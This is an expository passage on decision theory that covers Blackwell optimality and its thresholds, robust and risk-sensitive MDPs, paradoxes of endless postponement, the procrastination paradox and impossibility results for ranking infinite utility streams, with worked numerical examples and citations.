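The large plant is worth 2γ/(1 − γ), which equals 2/(1 − γ) − 2. Its gain is 2 and its bias is −2, the reward it loses during construction. As γ approaches 1, the gain term grows without limit, so a policy with a higher gain eventually has a higher value, whatever its bias. If two policies have the same gain, the one with the higher bias is better for γ close enough to 1. If their biases are also equal, the comparison depends on the first difference among the remaining terms, which are multiples of 1 − γ, (1 − γ)² and so on, and vanish as γ approaches 1.

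In 1969 Arthur Veinott extended this into a sequence of increasingly strict criteria. A policy is n-discount optimal if its lead in discounted value over every other policy, divided by (1 − γ)ⁿ, has a lower limit of at least 0 as γ approaches 1. The sequence starts at n = −1, where the lead is multiplied by 1 − γ, which gives the long-run average criterion. At n = 0 the lead is unchanged, which gives limit-discounted utilitarianism, and the policy must have the best bias among those with the best gain. At n = 1 the lead is divided by 1 − γ, so even a lead that shrinks in proportion to 1 − γ counts.

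A policy that satisfies one rung satisfies all the lower ones, and a Blackwell optimal policy satisfies every rung. It is therefore optimal under average overtaking, which is equivalent to rung 0 in finite MDPs. As Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz (2025) recall in *Thresholds for Sensitive Optimality and Blackwell Optimality in Stochastic Games*, every policy that satisfies rung n − 2 in an MDP with n states is already Blackwell optimal. If transitions are deterministic, far fewer rungs may be enough. When the rewards are also integers of bounded size, the number of rungs needed grows roughly like the square root of n.

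In simple cases, the rung n = 1 measures the number of steps a reward is delayed. A single reward of 1 delayed by k steps is worth γᵏ, or about 1 − k(1 − γ) when γ is close to 1, so the coefficient of 1 − γ is −k.

Higher rungs are harder to defend as part of anyone's goals. Suppose an agent can do nothing, or accept rewards of 1 now, −2 at the next step and 1 at the step after. The sequence has no effect on the gain, adds up to 0, and has no net delay, because the loss falls midway between the two positive rewards. Its discounted value is 1 − 2γ + γ² = (1 − γ)², which is positive for every γ below 1. A Blackwell optimal agent must therefore accept the sequence, and must refuse it with the signs reversed, though it is hard to see why anyone would care either way. These rungs mainly ensure that two policies tie only if they have the same value at every discount factor.

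### The alternating streams again

The choice between 2, 0, 2, 0, … and c, 2, 0, 2, … illustrates the ladder. Expanding the two discounted values in powers of 1 − γ gives the following terms.

| Term | 2, 0, 2, 0, … | c, 2, 0, 2, … |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | 1 | 1 |
| Bias | 1/2 | c − 1/2 |
| Multiple of 1 − γ | 1/4 | −1/4 |

The gains are always equal, and the biases are equal when c = 1, which is the tie that limit-discounted utilitarianism leaves. The next term breaks the tie in favour of 2, 0, 2, 0, …. The same preference follows from the gap between the discounted values, 2/(1 + γ) − c, which at c = 1 equals (1 − γ)/(1 + γ) and is positive at every γ below 1. The example has three states, so the rung n − 2 is 1, and the agent needs that rung to break the tie.

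If c is 1.01 instead, the second stream has the higher bias and is Blackwell optimal. But the first stream still has the higher discounted value for γ below about 0.98, so an agent with γ = 0.95 chooses it. In general, for c between 1 and 2, the best choice changes from the first stream to the second at γ = 2/c − 1.

| c | 1.1 | 1.01 | 1.001 | 1.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best choice changes at γ = | 0.818 | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.9998 |

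The switching point approaches 1 as c falls towards 1. At c = 1 there is no switching point, because the first stream is best at every γ. No single discount factor can replace Blackwell optimality in every environment, because for any γ below 1, an agent that discounts by γ picks the wrong stream when c is between 1 and 2/(1 + γ).

The mistake does little harm in this example, since at c = 1.01 the first stream is worse by only 0.01 under average overtaking, but the loss is far larger in other environments. The jump at c = 1 also means that when the streams are nearly tied, an error of one part in a million in the rewards could reverse their ranking.

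### How close to 1 is close enough?

The Blackwell threshold of an MDP is the smallest number such that any policy that is best for a discount factor above that number is Blackwell optimal. Grand-Clément and Petrik point out that this is stricter than the original definition, which requires only that the Blackwell optimal policy be among the best.

For example, suppose an agent can do nothing, or take rewards of 1, −4 and 4 at three successive steps. Taking the rewards is worth 1 − 4γ + 4γ² = (1 − 2γ)², which is never negative, so this policy is among the best at every γ. But at γ = 1/2 both policies are worth 0, and a program that solves the problem at that factor might return "do nothing", so the threshold is 1/2.

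Above the threshold, solving an ordinary discounted problem is enough to find a Blackwell-optimal policy, so it is useful to know how high the threshold can be. If rewards can be any numbers, there is no general bound below 1, because c in the alternating streams can be arbitrarily close to 1. Researchers therefore assume that rewards are whole numbers between −W and W and that all transition probabilities are fractions with a common denominator M. With c = 1.01, multiplying every reward by 100 gives 200, 101 and 0, so W is 200.

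Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) give the sharpest general bounds as of October 2026 in *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality*. They use the interest rate ρ = (1 − γ)/γ, which approaches 0 as γ approaches 1, and bound how close to 0 the last crossing can be. Earlier work compared every pair of policies, but they compare only policies that differ in a single state. This is enough because, at any discount factor, a policy is optimal exactly when no change to its action in a single state improves it.

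For each such pair, the sign of the difference in value is the sign of a polynomial in ρ with whole-number coefficients. If no coefficient is larger than H in size, no positive root can be smaller than 1/(2H). The reason is that the lowest nonzero coefficient is at least 1 in size, and for smaller values of ρ the remaining terms are too small to cancel it. Working out how large the coefficients can get gives

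1/ρ ≤ 4W × Mⁿ⁻¹ × B,

where n is the number of states and B is the number of ways to choose half of n + 1 objects (rounded down). For the alternating streams with c = 1.01, the bound is 4 × 200 × 1 × 6 = 4,800, and the true figure is 49.5.

The improvement is large when transitions are random. With ten states, M = 10 and W = 1, the 2025 bound of Gaubert and colleagues is about 9 × 10²⁸, and the new bound is about 1.8 × 10¹².

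The paper also constructs an MDP in which the discount factor must be very close to 1 before a discounting agent follows the Blackwell-optimal policy. An agent can stay where it is for 0 reward per step, or give up some reward to attempt to climb a chain of states. At each link it moves up with probability 1/M and otherwise falls back to the start. The top of the chain gives a reward of 1 per step forever. With ten states, M = 10 and a loss of 1 per attempt, an attempt succeeds one time in a billion. An agent that keeps trying will almost surely reach the top, so its gain is 1 instead of 0. The Blackwell-optimal policy is therefore to keep trying, which takes about a billion attempts on average. A discounting agent does the same only if 1/(1 − γ) is above roughly a billion. With twenty states, that threshold rises to roughly 10¹⁹.

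Previously, the worst known cases with random transitions had 1/(1 − threshold) of order 2ⁿᐟ³. The new example reaches 2ⁿ⁻¹ using only fair coin tosses. Its dependence on M matches the upper bound exactly, and it differs from that bound only by the factor B.

An agent with γ = 0.999999 thus gives up a permanent reward in an environment of ten states. This violates Blackwell optimality, though it is arguably sensible, since a reward of 1 per step takes a billion steps to make up for an initial loss of a billion. A larger fixed γ fails in the same way on a slightly longer chain. How large γ must be depends on the environment, so a designer who doesn't know how large or how random the environment is cannot set it.

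Thresholds do not get as close to 1 in MDPs without randomness. For rewards of limited size, the known upper bounds on 1/(1 − threshold) are of order exp(c√n log n), where c is a constant. In the hard cases, the agent can stay put for a reward of 0 or go round a loop of states whose rewards are the coefficients of a polynomial. Going round is worthwhile exactly when the polynomial is positive at γ, so finding a high threshold means finding a polynomial with small whole-number coefficients and a root just below 1. Allamigeon and colleagues raise the worst known case from order exp(cn¹ᐟ⁵√log n) to exp(c(n log n)¹ᐟ³), which is still below the upper bounds.

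The lower rungs don't require a discount factor nearly as close to 1. In an MDP with 100 states, no randomness and rewards of −1, 0 or 1, the paper's bounds guarantee the best gain once 1/ρ is above about 670,000, and the best bias as well once it is above about 16 million. The bound for all rungs together is about 8 × 10²⁹. A designer who cares only about gain and bias can therefore discount much more heavily.

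### Computing a Blackwell optimal policy

Linear programming can still handle thresholds this close to 1, because its running time depends on the number of digits needed to write γ, and 1 − 10⁻¹² needs only twelve. Grand-Clément and Petrik used this to obtain polynomial-time algorithms for MDPs by solving a single discounted problem, without any assumption about which states can be reached from which. Simpler methods that repeatedly update the values or the policy do worse, because the known upper bounds on their number of rounds grow with 1/(1 − γ).

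Two older approaches avoid choosing a discount factor. One treats γ as a variable and solves a linear program whose numbers are power series. It finds all the intervals of discount factors and the best policies for each in finitely many operations, but nobody has proved a useful limit on how many. The other works through Veinott's increasingly strict optimality criteria in order. It runs in polynomial time, solving 3(n + 1) linear programs for n states. In 2023 Grand-Clément and Petrik knew of no public implementation of either approach.

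Adding an opponent makes the problem harder, even if the players take turns and see everything. Blackwell optimal strategies still exist in such games, but according to Allamigeon and colleagues, no one knew in October 2026 whether a polynomial-time algorithm could find them.

All these methods need the exact transition probabilities. An agent that estimates them from experience cannot in general find an exactly Blackwell optimal policy, because an arbitrarily small error can reverse a near tie, but it can still find a policy with nearly the best gain. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, show that solving the estimated MDP with a suitable discount factor does this with as few samples as possible, up to a constant factor. The number of samples and the patience required both grow in proportion to how much the best bias varies between states, so the right discount factor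 again depends on the environment.

### When no policy stays best

The existence proof requires that there are finitely many candidate policies and that their values cross only finitely many times as γ approaches 1. Either condition can fail in a robust MDP, where the agent knows only a set containing the transition probabilities and judges each policy by its worst case within that set. *Beyond discounted returns* (Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille, 2023) constructs a robust MDP in which the agent chooses between two actions, and the better one switches infinitely often as γ approaches 1.

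Each of the two actions has its own set of possible transition probabilities, and the boundaries of these sets are curves that cross infinitely often. As γ rises, the worst case for each action moves along its boundary, and the better action changes whenever the two worst cases meet at a crossing. These changes continue however close γ gets to 1, so no policy is Blackwell optimal.

This failure requires a somewhat contrived example. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that, when the worst case is chosen separately for each action, a Blackwell optimal policy exists if the sets of possible probabilities can be described with polynomials and exponentials. This includes nearly all sets used in practice, such as all probabilities within a given distance of an estimate. Functions built this way can change direction only finitely many times on an interval, so the values of two policies can't keep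 crossing as the discount factor approaches 1.

A second example needs no strange curves. The agent makes one choice between two actions, and a single unknown probability p governs both:

- The first action leads, with probability p, to a reward of 1 at every step, starting now, and otherwise to nothing.
- The second action leads, with probability p, to a reward of 1 now and nothing later, and otherwise to nothing now and 1 at every later step.

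Suppose the agent takes the first action with probability x, and let G = γ/(1 − γ), the discounted value of receiving 1 at every later step. The agent's worst case is the smaller of 1 + xG (when p = 1) and (1 − x)G (when p = 0). For γ above 1/2, it maximizes this worst case by making the two equal, which gives x = 1 − 1/(2γ). That is 0.444 at γ = 0.9, 0.495 at γ = 0.99 and 0.4995 at γ = 0.999. No policy is therefore best for more than one discount factor above 1/2.

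The obvious compromise is the limit, x = 1/2. Its worst-case value is 1/2 below the best at every γ above 1/2, so the gap doesn't vanish as γ approaches 1. For any other fixed x, the gap grows without bound. Therefore no policy is best under the limit criterion either, although x = 1/2 gives the best worst-case average.

When the worst case is chosen separately for each action, a weaker property holds even if the curves cross endlessly. Grand-Clément and colleagues multiply values by 1 − γ to measure reward per step, and ask for a policy that is within any given margin of the best for all γ close enough to 1. One deterministic stationary policy achieves this for every margin. But among deterministic stationary policies, this property is equivalent to having the best worst-case average reward, which is only the lowest rung of the ladder.

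When one unknown probability governs several actions, a policy that is best for a discount factor close to 1 can do badly even on average reward. In a robust version of the Big Match, the opponent plays right with a fixed but unknown probability. For each γ, stopping with probability 1 − γ at every step is a best policy for a discounting agent. The agent takes about 1/(1 − γ) steps to stop, so it collects enough reward beforehand to do well under discounting. But if the opponent always plays right, the agent eventually stops and gets 0 forever, so its worst-case average is 0 however close γ is to 1. The agent could guarantee an average of 1/2 by tossing a fair coin once to decide whether to stop immediately or never stop.

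Attitudes to risk cause a different difficulty. Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*, study agents that maximise not the expected total but

(1/θ) ln E[exp(θ × total reward)],

which penalises variation when θ is negative. Discounting shrinks later rewards, and this formula penalises small gambles proportionally less than large ones, so the agent becomes less averse to risk as the steps go by. Its best policy usually changes with the date, and the finite list of stationary policies no longer covers every candidate.

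In a slightly simplified version of an example by Pitera and Stettner, an agent chooses between two options at every second step. The riskier option gives a 50% chance of a reward of 8 at the next step. The safer option gives a reward of 1 immediately and a 10% chance of 8 at the next step. Before discounting, the expected reward is 4 for the riskier option and 1.8 for the safer one. With θ = −1 and γ = 0.99, the agent chooses the safer option at first, then switches permanently to the riskier one after about 55 steps. Under a fixed discount factor, a cautious agent in a finite MDP always ends up acting as if it were indifferent to risk, though a larger γ delays the switch.

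A modified version of Blackwell's theorem still holds for these agents. For each step, if γ is close enough to 1, the rule that the discounting agent uses at that step would maximise the risk-sensitive long-run average if followed forever. How close γ must be depends on the step, and the result again concerns only the average. Pitera and Stettner prove it for finitely many states and actions, and they note that with infinitely many states even a risk-neutral agent may have no Blackwell optimal policy.

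## Endless postponement when the possibilities are infinite

Grand-Clément and Petrik guarantee that an MDP with finitely many states and actions has a Blackwell optimal policy, which also has the best long-run average reward. In such an MDP, an agent that keeps waiting eventually runs out of new states to reach. A prize that grows with every step of waiting needs a separate state for each size, so a finite MDP cannot include such a prize, and the guarantee does not apply.

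### A prize that grows while the agent waits

Peter Vallentyne's *Infinity in ethics* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001) describes a choice that recurs at every step. At step 1 the agent can take one unit of value or postpone, at step 2 it can take two units or postpone, and so on. It can take a prize only once, and it gets nothing if it postpones forever. The table shows when the agent should take the prize under each criterion, for this problem and two similar ones.

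| Criterion | Prize of n at step n | Prize of 1 − 1/n | Prize of 1.02ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting, γ = 0.99 | Step 99 or 100 | Step 10 or 11 | No best step |
| Quadratic weights | Step 1 | Step 2 | No best step |
| Long-run average | All tie, even never | All tie, even never | All tie, even never |
| Overtaking | No best step | No best step | No best step |
| Blackwell optimality | No best step | No best step | No best step |

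If the prize at step n is n, waiting from step n to step n + 1 multiplies its discounted value by γ(n + 1)/n. Waiting therefore helps only while n is below γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 at γ = 0.99. If n didn't have to be a whole number, the discounted value would peak at n = 1/ln(1/γ), or about 99.5.

A single prize of any size adds nothing to the long-run average, so every policy scores 0 by that measure. Under overtaking, an agent that takes the prize at step n + 1 instead of step n is behind by n for one step and ahead by 1 from then on. Taking the prize later therefore always ranks higher, but never taking it ranks lowest. Average overtaking and limit-discounted utilitarianism give the same ranking.

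No policy here is Blackwell optimal, because it would have to stay best as γ approaches 1, and the best date to stop waiting keeps moving later. That date is about 1,000 at γ = 0.999 and about a million at γ = 0.999999. At any given step, an agent with γ close enough to 1 waits, so the limit of the best policies is to wait at every step, which earns nothing and is the worst policy available.

Randomising does not help. Suppose that an agent that still has the choice at step n takes the prize with probability 1/(n + 1). Step n then adds 1/(n + 1) to its expected total. These amounts add up to infinity, so this lottery eventually overtakes any plan to take the prize at a fixed step. But postponing every outcome of the lottery by one step is better still, by an amount that approaches 1. It is also strange to prefer the lottery to waiting for a prize of a million, since the lottery has a 50%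 chance of yielding a prize of 1 and a 90% chance of yielding a prize of 9 or less.

Discounting also fails if the prize grows fast enough. If the prize is worth 1.02ⁿ at step n and γ = 0.99, each step of waiting multiplies the discounted value by 1.0098, so the agent never takes the prize. Every date has a finite discounted value and discounting ranks all of them, but none is best, because waiting one more step is always better. At γ = 0.98 the factor is 0.9996, and the agent takes the prize at step 1.

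An optimal rule can fail to exist even when the discounted values stay below a fixed limit. In *A Counterexample in Discounted Dynamic Programming*, Hordijk and Tijms (1972) prove that no rule, randomised or not, is optimal when the prize in state i is (1 − 1/i)/γⁱ and each step of waiting moves the agent up one state. Discounting cancels the growth from 1/γⁱ and leaves only the factor 1 − 1/i, which rises with every step but never reaches 1.

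An agent whose horizon grows with its age, as it does under quadratic weights, can be made to wait forever by much slower prize growth than an agent with a fixed horizon, as under geometric weights. If the prize at step n is n², its value under quadratic weights is n/(n + 1), which rises forever, so the agent never takes it. Under geometric weights with γ = 0.99, the agent takes it at step 199.

### Lazy immortal agents

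Postponement can occur even when rewards are bounded, as with the prize of 1 − 1/n, which Hutter also uses. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) gives another example under the heading "Immortal agents are lazy". An agent that works for √l days in a row can then take l days of holiday. It receives a reward of 0 for each day of work and 1 for each day of earned holiday.

An agent that knows it will live for 110 days should work for the first 10 and take the other 100 off. Splitting the work into shorter periods would cost it holidays. If it alternated between two days of work and four days off, it would be on holiday for only two thirds of its life. With a lifetime of a million days, it should start with about 1,000 days of work. As the lifetime grows, the first holiday recedes, and in the limit the agent works every day and never gets a reward. ("Lazy" is an odd word for this.)

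This failure comes from taking the limit of plans for finite lifetimes. Under the long-run average, an agent that can keep track of time has an optimal plan in this example. It can work one day and rest one, work two and rest four, work three and rest nine, and so on. The share of working days falls to zero, so the plan's gain is 1, the highest possible.

There is still no best plan under the overtaking criterion. Suppose a plan includes 10 days of work, 100 days off, another 10 days of work and another 100 days off. The agent could instead work for the first 15 of those 220 days and rest for the other 205, which adds five days off and leaves the rest of the plan unchanged. By merging enough work periods, the agent can improve any plan that contains infinitely many of them. A plan with finitely many work periods earns only finitely many days off.

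Hutter added that letting γ approach 1 can cause the same problem as letting the lifetime grow. He was unsure whether the choice of lifetime matters much once it is large and simple to describe, such as 2 to the power 2¹⁶, or whether it would become a central problem for planning.

### Koopmans's postponed splurge

Economists encountered endless postponement in the theory of growth. In *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* (1965), Koopmans studied an economy that produces output from capital and labour while its population grows at a constant rate. A planner adds up utility per head over all future time, discounted at some rate. Zero is the lowest discount rate at which a best path exists.

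A discount rate of zero on utility per head gives every date the same weight, so each person in a larger generation counts for less. To count people equally, the planner has to multiply utility per head by the size of the population. If the population grows by 1% a year, this amounts to a discount rate of −1%, and no best path exists.

Shiell (2005), in *Population, Impartiality and Sustainability in the Neoclassical Growth Model*, explains why postponement can be endless. Saving builds up capital, which people can later run down in a burst of extra consumption. Although utility per person has an upper limit in this model, the number of people who can share the splurge grows without limit. If the population grows by 1% a year, a delay of 70 years doubles that number. It is therefore always better to delay the splurge further, and in the limit people save everything. Koopmans called this "the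 paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge".

Koopmans concluded that a future without end puts "mathematical limits on the autonomy of ethical thought". The difficulty arises from endless growth. Koopmans noted that an infinite number of people does not fully explain it, since Ramsey had found a solution for a population of constant size.

Rendall observes in *Discounting and the Argument from Demandingness* that economists often cite the postponed splurge as a reason to discount. The argument supports a specific minimum rate. In Koopmans's model, a planner who weights people equally except for when they live must discount each person's utility at least as fast as the population grows. A very low rate that reflects only the risk of extinction might not be enough.

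Shiell avoids discounting by excluding every path on which consumption per head ever falls. A splurge ends in such a fall, so nobody has a reason to save for one. The best remaining path rises steadily to the highest level of consumption that the economy can sustain. This approach violates the Pareto principle, because some of the excluded paths give certain people more and nobody less. Shiell accepts that more is not always better.

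### When infinitely many states still allow a best policy

An MDP with one state for each whole number can lack a best policy even if all its costs are bounded. *Denumerable State Markovian Decision Processes* (Derman, 1966) gives an example by Ashok Maitra in which an agent tries to keep its average cost low. At each level i, the agent can climb to the next level or settle permanently. Each step before it settles has a cost of 1, and each step after it settles at level i has a smaller cost, say 1/i.

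The agent can bring its average cost as close to 0 as it likes by settling high enough. But no policy is best, because any policy with some chance of settling has an average cost above 0, and climbing forever has a cost of 1 per step.

*On the existence of optimal stationary policies for average Markov decision processes* (Xia, Guo and Cao, 2020) describes a very similar example, from a textbook by Martin Puterman, that does have a best policy. The agent gets 1 − 1/i for each step it stays at level i and 0 for each step it climbs, but it can start climbing again at any time. If it stays for i steps at each level i and then moves up, its average reward approaches 1, the highest possible. No deterministic stationary policy can do this, because such a policy always takes the same action in a given state, and here the agent has to stay at first and leave later.

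Maitra's example has no best policy because settling is permanent. Ross proves in *Non-Discounted Denumerable Markovian Decision Models* that a best policy always exists if the agent has a replacement action, like the owner of a machine who can always install a new one. If Maitra's agent could return to the start, it could settle at level 1 for a while, go back, settle at level 2 for much longer, and so on. Its average cost would then approach 0.

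Sometimes the best stationary policy has to randomise. In another of Derman's examples, the agent moves at random from a base state to some level i, where it can stay or return to the base. Costs fall towards zero at higher levels but never reach it. If the agent always stays when it reaches a certain level, it may get stuck there and incur that level's cost forever. If it never stays at any level, it keeps incurring the cost of the base. It does better by returning from each level with a small probability. Suppose the agent moves from the base to level i with probability 1/2ⁱ and returns from it with probability 1/2ⁱ at each step. Each level then adds 1 to the expected length of a round trip, so the expected length is infinite. The agent spends a vanishing share of its time at any particular level, and its average cost falls to 0.

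Derman also gives a condition that guarantees a best stationary policy for the average. There must be a number g and a bounded list of numbers vᵢ, one for each state, such that in every state

g + vᵢ = the lowest available value of (cost now + expected v of the next state).

Here g is the average cost, and vᵢ measures the disadvantage of starting in state i. Maitra's example violates the condition because the agent's state never changes once it has settled at level i. The equation then requires g to equal 1/i, and no single number can equal 1/i for every i.

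Xia and colleagues instead use continuity. They treat two policies as close if they choose the same actions in the first k states, for some large k. If close policies always have nearly the same value, a best policy exists. To see why, take a list of policies whose values approach the best possible value. Each state offers only finitely many actions, so infinitely many policies on the list agree in the first state. Infinitely many of those also agree in the second. Continuing this way defines a limit policy, which by continuity reaches the best value.

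In Puterman's example, the policy "settle at level i" approaches "climb forever" as i grows. Its value rises towards 1, but climbing forever has value 0, so the value jumps at the limit. If instead climbing gives a reward of 0 and settling at level i gives −1/i per step, the value does not jump, and climbing forever is the best policy.

A utility function is continuous at infinity if changes that begin late enough can make only a small difference to it. Discounted utility with bounded rewards has this property, because nearly all the weight lies before some date. Derman notes that a discounted problem with bounded rewards always has a best stationary policy if each state has finitely many actions, even if there are infinitely many states.

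Different criteria can also favor different policies in ways that finite MDPs rule out. In *Averaging vs. Discounting in Dynamic Programming*, Flynn (1974) constructs a problem with bounded rewards in which a Blackwell optimal policy does not have the best average. To see how this can happen, suppose an agent can choose between Hutter's doubling stream, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, …, and a steady 0.4. The doubling stream's discounted value per step stays close to 0.5 as γ approaches 1, so it is the Blackwell optimal choice. But its average keeps returning to 1/3, so the steady 0.4 is better by the lower limit of the average.

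### The procrastination paradox

In the procrastination paradox, a series of agents can postpone acting forever even though acting immediately would be optimal. Each time step has its own agent, which can press a button. An agent gets a utility of 1 if it or any later agent presses the button, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose every agent presses the button unless it can prove that a later agent will. The first agent knows that the second follows this rule, so either the second will press the button or it will have a proof that a later agent will. If the first agent trusts the second agent's proofs, it can conclude that some later agent will press the button, so it does nothing. Every later agent can reason the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

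The forum post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* reproduces the problem with probabilities instead of proofs. A reflective oracle answers questions about how likely a program is to output 1, even if the program itself consults the oracle. Let Bᵢ be the claim that agent i or a later agent presses the button. Agent i has to press if the oracle gives Bᵢ₊₁ a probability below 1, and otherwise it may press or not.

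If some Bᵢ had a probability below 1, then Bᵢ₊₁ would too, because Bᵢ is true whenever Bᵢ₊₁ is. Agent i would then have to press the button, which would make Bᵢ certain. This is a contradiction, so the oracle must give every Bᵢ a probability of 1. But then no particular agent has to press. The oracle can consistently give a probability of 1 to somebody pressing the button even if nobody ever does. This is possible because the program for Bᵢ checks only agent i directly and relies on the oracle's answer about Bᵢ₊₁ for the later agents. That answer depends in turn on the answer about Bᵢ₊₂, and so on forever.

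A commenter on the post attributed the problem to a chain of reasoning with no base case. Each agent's conclusion depends on the next agent's, and none depends on an agent actually pressing the button. The chain would have a base case if the universe were finite or if the first agent built in a countdown. For instance, each agent could be required to give its successor a smaller whole number than it received, and the agent that received 0 would have to press the button.

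The other diagnosis is that the utility function is not continuous at infinity. Pressing at step n is worth 1 for every n, but never pressing is worth 0. The post mentions a suggestion to allow only utility functions that sufficiently late actions barely affect, and then try to prove that the agents act optimally. Its author thought this would probably work but was unsure about wanting such a utility function. It would imply that, for some length of time, a wonderful civilization that lasts that long and then dies is almost as good as one that lasts forever.

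The paradox matters to researchers who want an AI system to be able to trust the successors it builds, which may build successors of their own. Agents that press the button are easy to design, but they lack the kind of trust the researchers want. One participant in the discussion found the problem hard to take seriously because so many ways of reasoning fail in infinite situations. That is a fair point about the button, but a designer who relies on a proof that each system can trust the next still needs to know that the proof does not permit endless delay.

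### Settling for less, or ruling such worlds out

If no policy is best, an agent might accept one that is nearly best, which works when the values have a finite upper limit. An agent willing to lose 0.001 can take the prize of 1 − 1/n at step 1,000, or settle at level 1,000 in Maitra's example. *Blackwell Optimality in Markov Decision Processes with Partial Observation* proves that, for any margin, a finite MDP in which the agent cannot fully observe the state has a strategy that stays within that margin of the best for every γ close enough to 1. An exactly Blackwell optimal strategy may not exist.

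With a prize of n and no discounting, no date is nearly best, because some later date always brings a million times as much. Nearly best policies can also require a lot of memory. *Strategy Complexity of Mean Payoff, Total Payoff and Point Payoff Objectives* (Mayr and Munday, 2021) studies agents that try to maximise the probability that their average reward does not stay below zero in the long run. The paper constructs an MDP in which one of several branches is repeatedly picked at random and the agent has to pick the matching one. The number of branches grows without limit, so an agent with a clock and any fixed amount of other memory cannot come close to the best result. An agent with a clock and a running total of its past rewards can.

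A satisficing agent looks for an outcome that is good enough. If 100 units are enough, taking the prize at step 100 is acceptable, but so is postponing, since more will be available later. The same is true at every later step, so an agent that judges one act at a time may still postpone forever. In his Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Vallentyne suggests judging whole strategies instead, which allows "take the prize at step 100" but rules out "always postpone". MDP theory already compares whole policies, but this doesn't prevent endless postponement if the agent chooses afresh at every step. At step 100 it could adopt "take the prize at step 200", which is also good enough, and then postpone again in the same way at step 200.

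The agent therefore has to take the prize on the date it chose, even though its criterion still ranks waiting one more step higher. Its designer could ensure this by removing the option to wait longer, or by building an agent that keeps to its earlier plans. Neither method determines which date to choose, since every reason for choosing step 1,000 over step 100 is also a reason for choosing step 10,000 over step 1,000.

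A deadline prevents endless postponement, though agents may still delay. In *It's Rational for AI Agents to Procrastinate*, Schiavone, Cohen and McIlraith model agents that share a costly task and must complete a certain number of actions within a fixed number of steps. They find that a rational agent tends to put off its share of the work. An agent with a deadline also delays when a prize grows over time, waiting until the last step to take it.

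One can also deny that prizes could grow forever in the real world. Endless growth seems to need unlimited resources, and an agent with bounded resources would face something more like a finite MDP. *Limited factors and why optimal growth has led to destruction* (2025) supports this reply for growth theory. It finds that when a limited factor caps the amount of capital, a very patient planner reaches the cap in finite time and keeps consumption steady from then on.

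A cap ensures that a best policy exists, but that policy may not be sensible. If the prize stops growing after a trillion steps, a Blackwell optimal agent waits a trillion steps to take it, and until then it behaves just like an agent that will never take it.

The agent also has to be certain that a cap exists. Suppose growth will stop at some unknown time, the expected final size is finite, and the prize stays available afterward. An undiscounted agent does best to wait until growth stops and then take the prize. But if there is a probability p that growth never stops, waiting for it to stop may bring nothing, so the agent needs a deadline for taking the prize even if it is still growing. Postponing the deadline by one step always raises the expected prize by at least p, so there is again no best policy, however small p is.

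## What infinite ethics proves about fair rankings of infinite futures

Discounting, the long-run average and overtaking each have a different fault. Economists and philosophers who study infinite ethics (the evaluation of outcomes that affect infinitely many people or times) have asked whether any ranking could avoid all such faults. They have proved that no ranking can meet certain combinations of reasonable requirements, and that other combinations can be met only by rankings that nobody can write down.

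### Six demands

The theorems concern rankings of all the streams that one can build from a given set of possible rewards, such as 0 and 1, or all numbers from 0 to 1. The rankings are transitive, and one might also want them to satisfy six demands:

- Strong Pareto: a stream that is better at some step and no worse at any other is better.
- Finite anonymity: swapping the rewards of finitely many steps makes no difference.
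- Completeness: of any two streams, either one is better or they are equally good.
- Continuity: if one stream is strictly better than another, it remains better after any small enough change to both. The size of a change is the most it alters the reward at any step.
- Numerical value: every stream has a score, which is a real number, and better streams have higher scores.
- Explicit definition: one can state the rule that ranks the streams.

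Finite anonymity is the fairness condition. Peter Diamond introduced it in 1965 to express equal treatment of all generations, which are usually the steps in economic models. For a single agent, the same condition expresses patience. Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, points out that a perfectly patient agent doesn't mind what order a finite set of rewards arrives in.

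The difficulties come from requiring both finite anonymity and strong Pareto. Geometric discounting with bounded rewards meets every demand except finite anonymity, and a rule that treats all streams as equally good fails only strong Pareto.

### Why a fair ranking cannot be continuous or numerical

Diamond proved that no complete ranking satisfies strong Pareto, finite anonymity and continuity if rewards can be any numbers from 0 to 1. To see the conflict, take a stream s that moves back and forth between 0 and 1 in smaller and smaller steps:

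0, 1/2, 1, 1/2, 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0, 1/4, …

1. Take a 0 from some late step n, move it to the front, and delay the n − 1 rewards before it by one step each. This rearranges only finitely many rewards, so the new stream is exactly as good as s.
2. Compare the new stream with (0, s), which starts with an extra 0 and then continues with all of s. The two agree for the first n steps. After that they differ by at most one of the small moves that s makes from step n onwards.
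3. A later n makes this difference as small as we like. By continuity, s must be exactly as good as (0, s).
4. If we move a late 1 to the front instead, the same argument shows that s is exactly as good as (1, s).

So (0, s) and (1, s) are equally good. But (1, s) is better at the first step and identical afterwards, so strong Pareto ranks it higher.

The obvious reply is to give up continuity. *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto* (Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti, 2021) quotes the economist Lars-Gunnar Svensson's remark that continuity reflects a value judgement here and is not just a mathematical assumption. For example, continuity is incompatible with the view that a gain at every step for ever, however tiny, outweighs a loss of 1 at a single step.

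Even without continuity, no real-valued score satisfies both strong Pareto and finite anonymity, as Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003. This holds even if the only possible rewards are 0 and 1. One can prove it by counting. Let q₁, q₂, q₃, … be a list of all the fractions between 0 and 1. For every real number r between 0 and 1, let x(r) be the stream with a 1 at step n if qₙ is below r, and a 0 otherwise. Let x⁺(r) be the same stream with one of its 0s changed to a 1.

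By strong Pareto, x⁺(r) has a higher score than x(r), so there is an interval between the two scores. For any larger number r′, the stream x(r′) has 1s wherever x(r) does, and infinitely many others. After at most one swap, x(r′) is at least as good as x⁺(r) at every step and better at some, so it has a higher score. The interval for r′ therefore lies entirely above the interval for r. Every interval contains a fraction, so each real number between 0 and 1 would have a fraction of its own. That is impossible, because one can list the fractions but not the real numbers.

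Incomplete rankings can have this problem too. *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams* (Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero, 2007) shows that no real-valued score preserves von Weizsäcker's version of overtaking, which ranks only some pairs of utility streams.

### A complete ranking that nobody can write down

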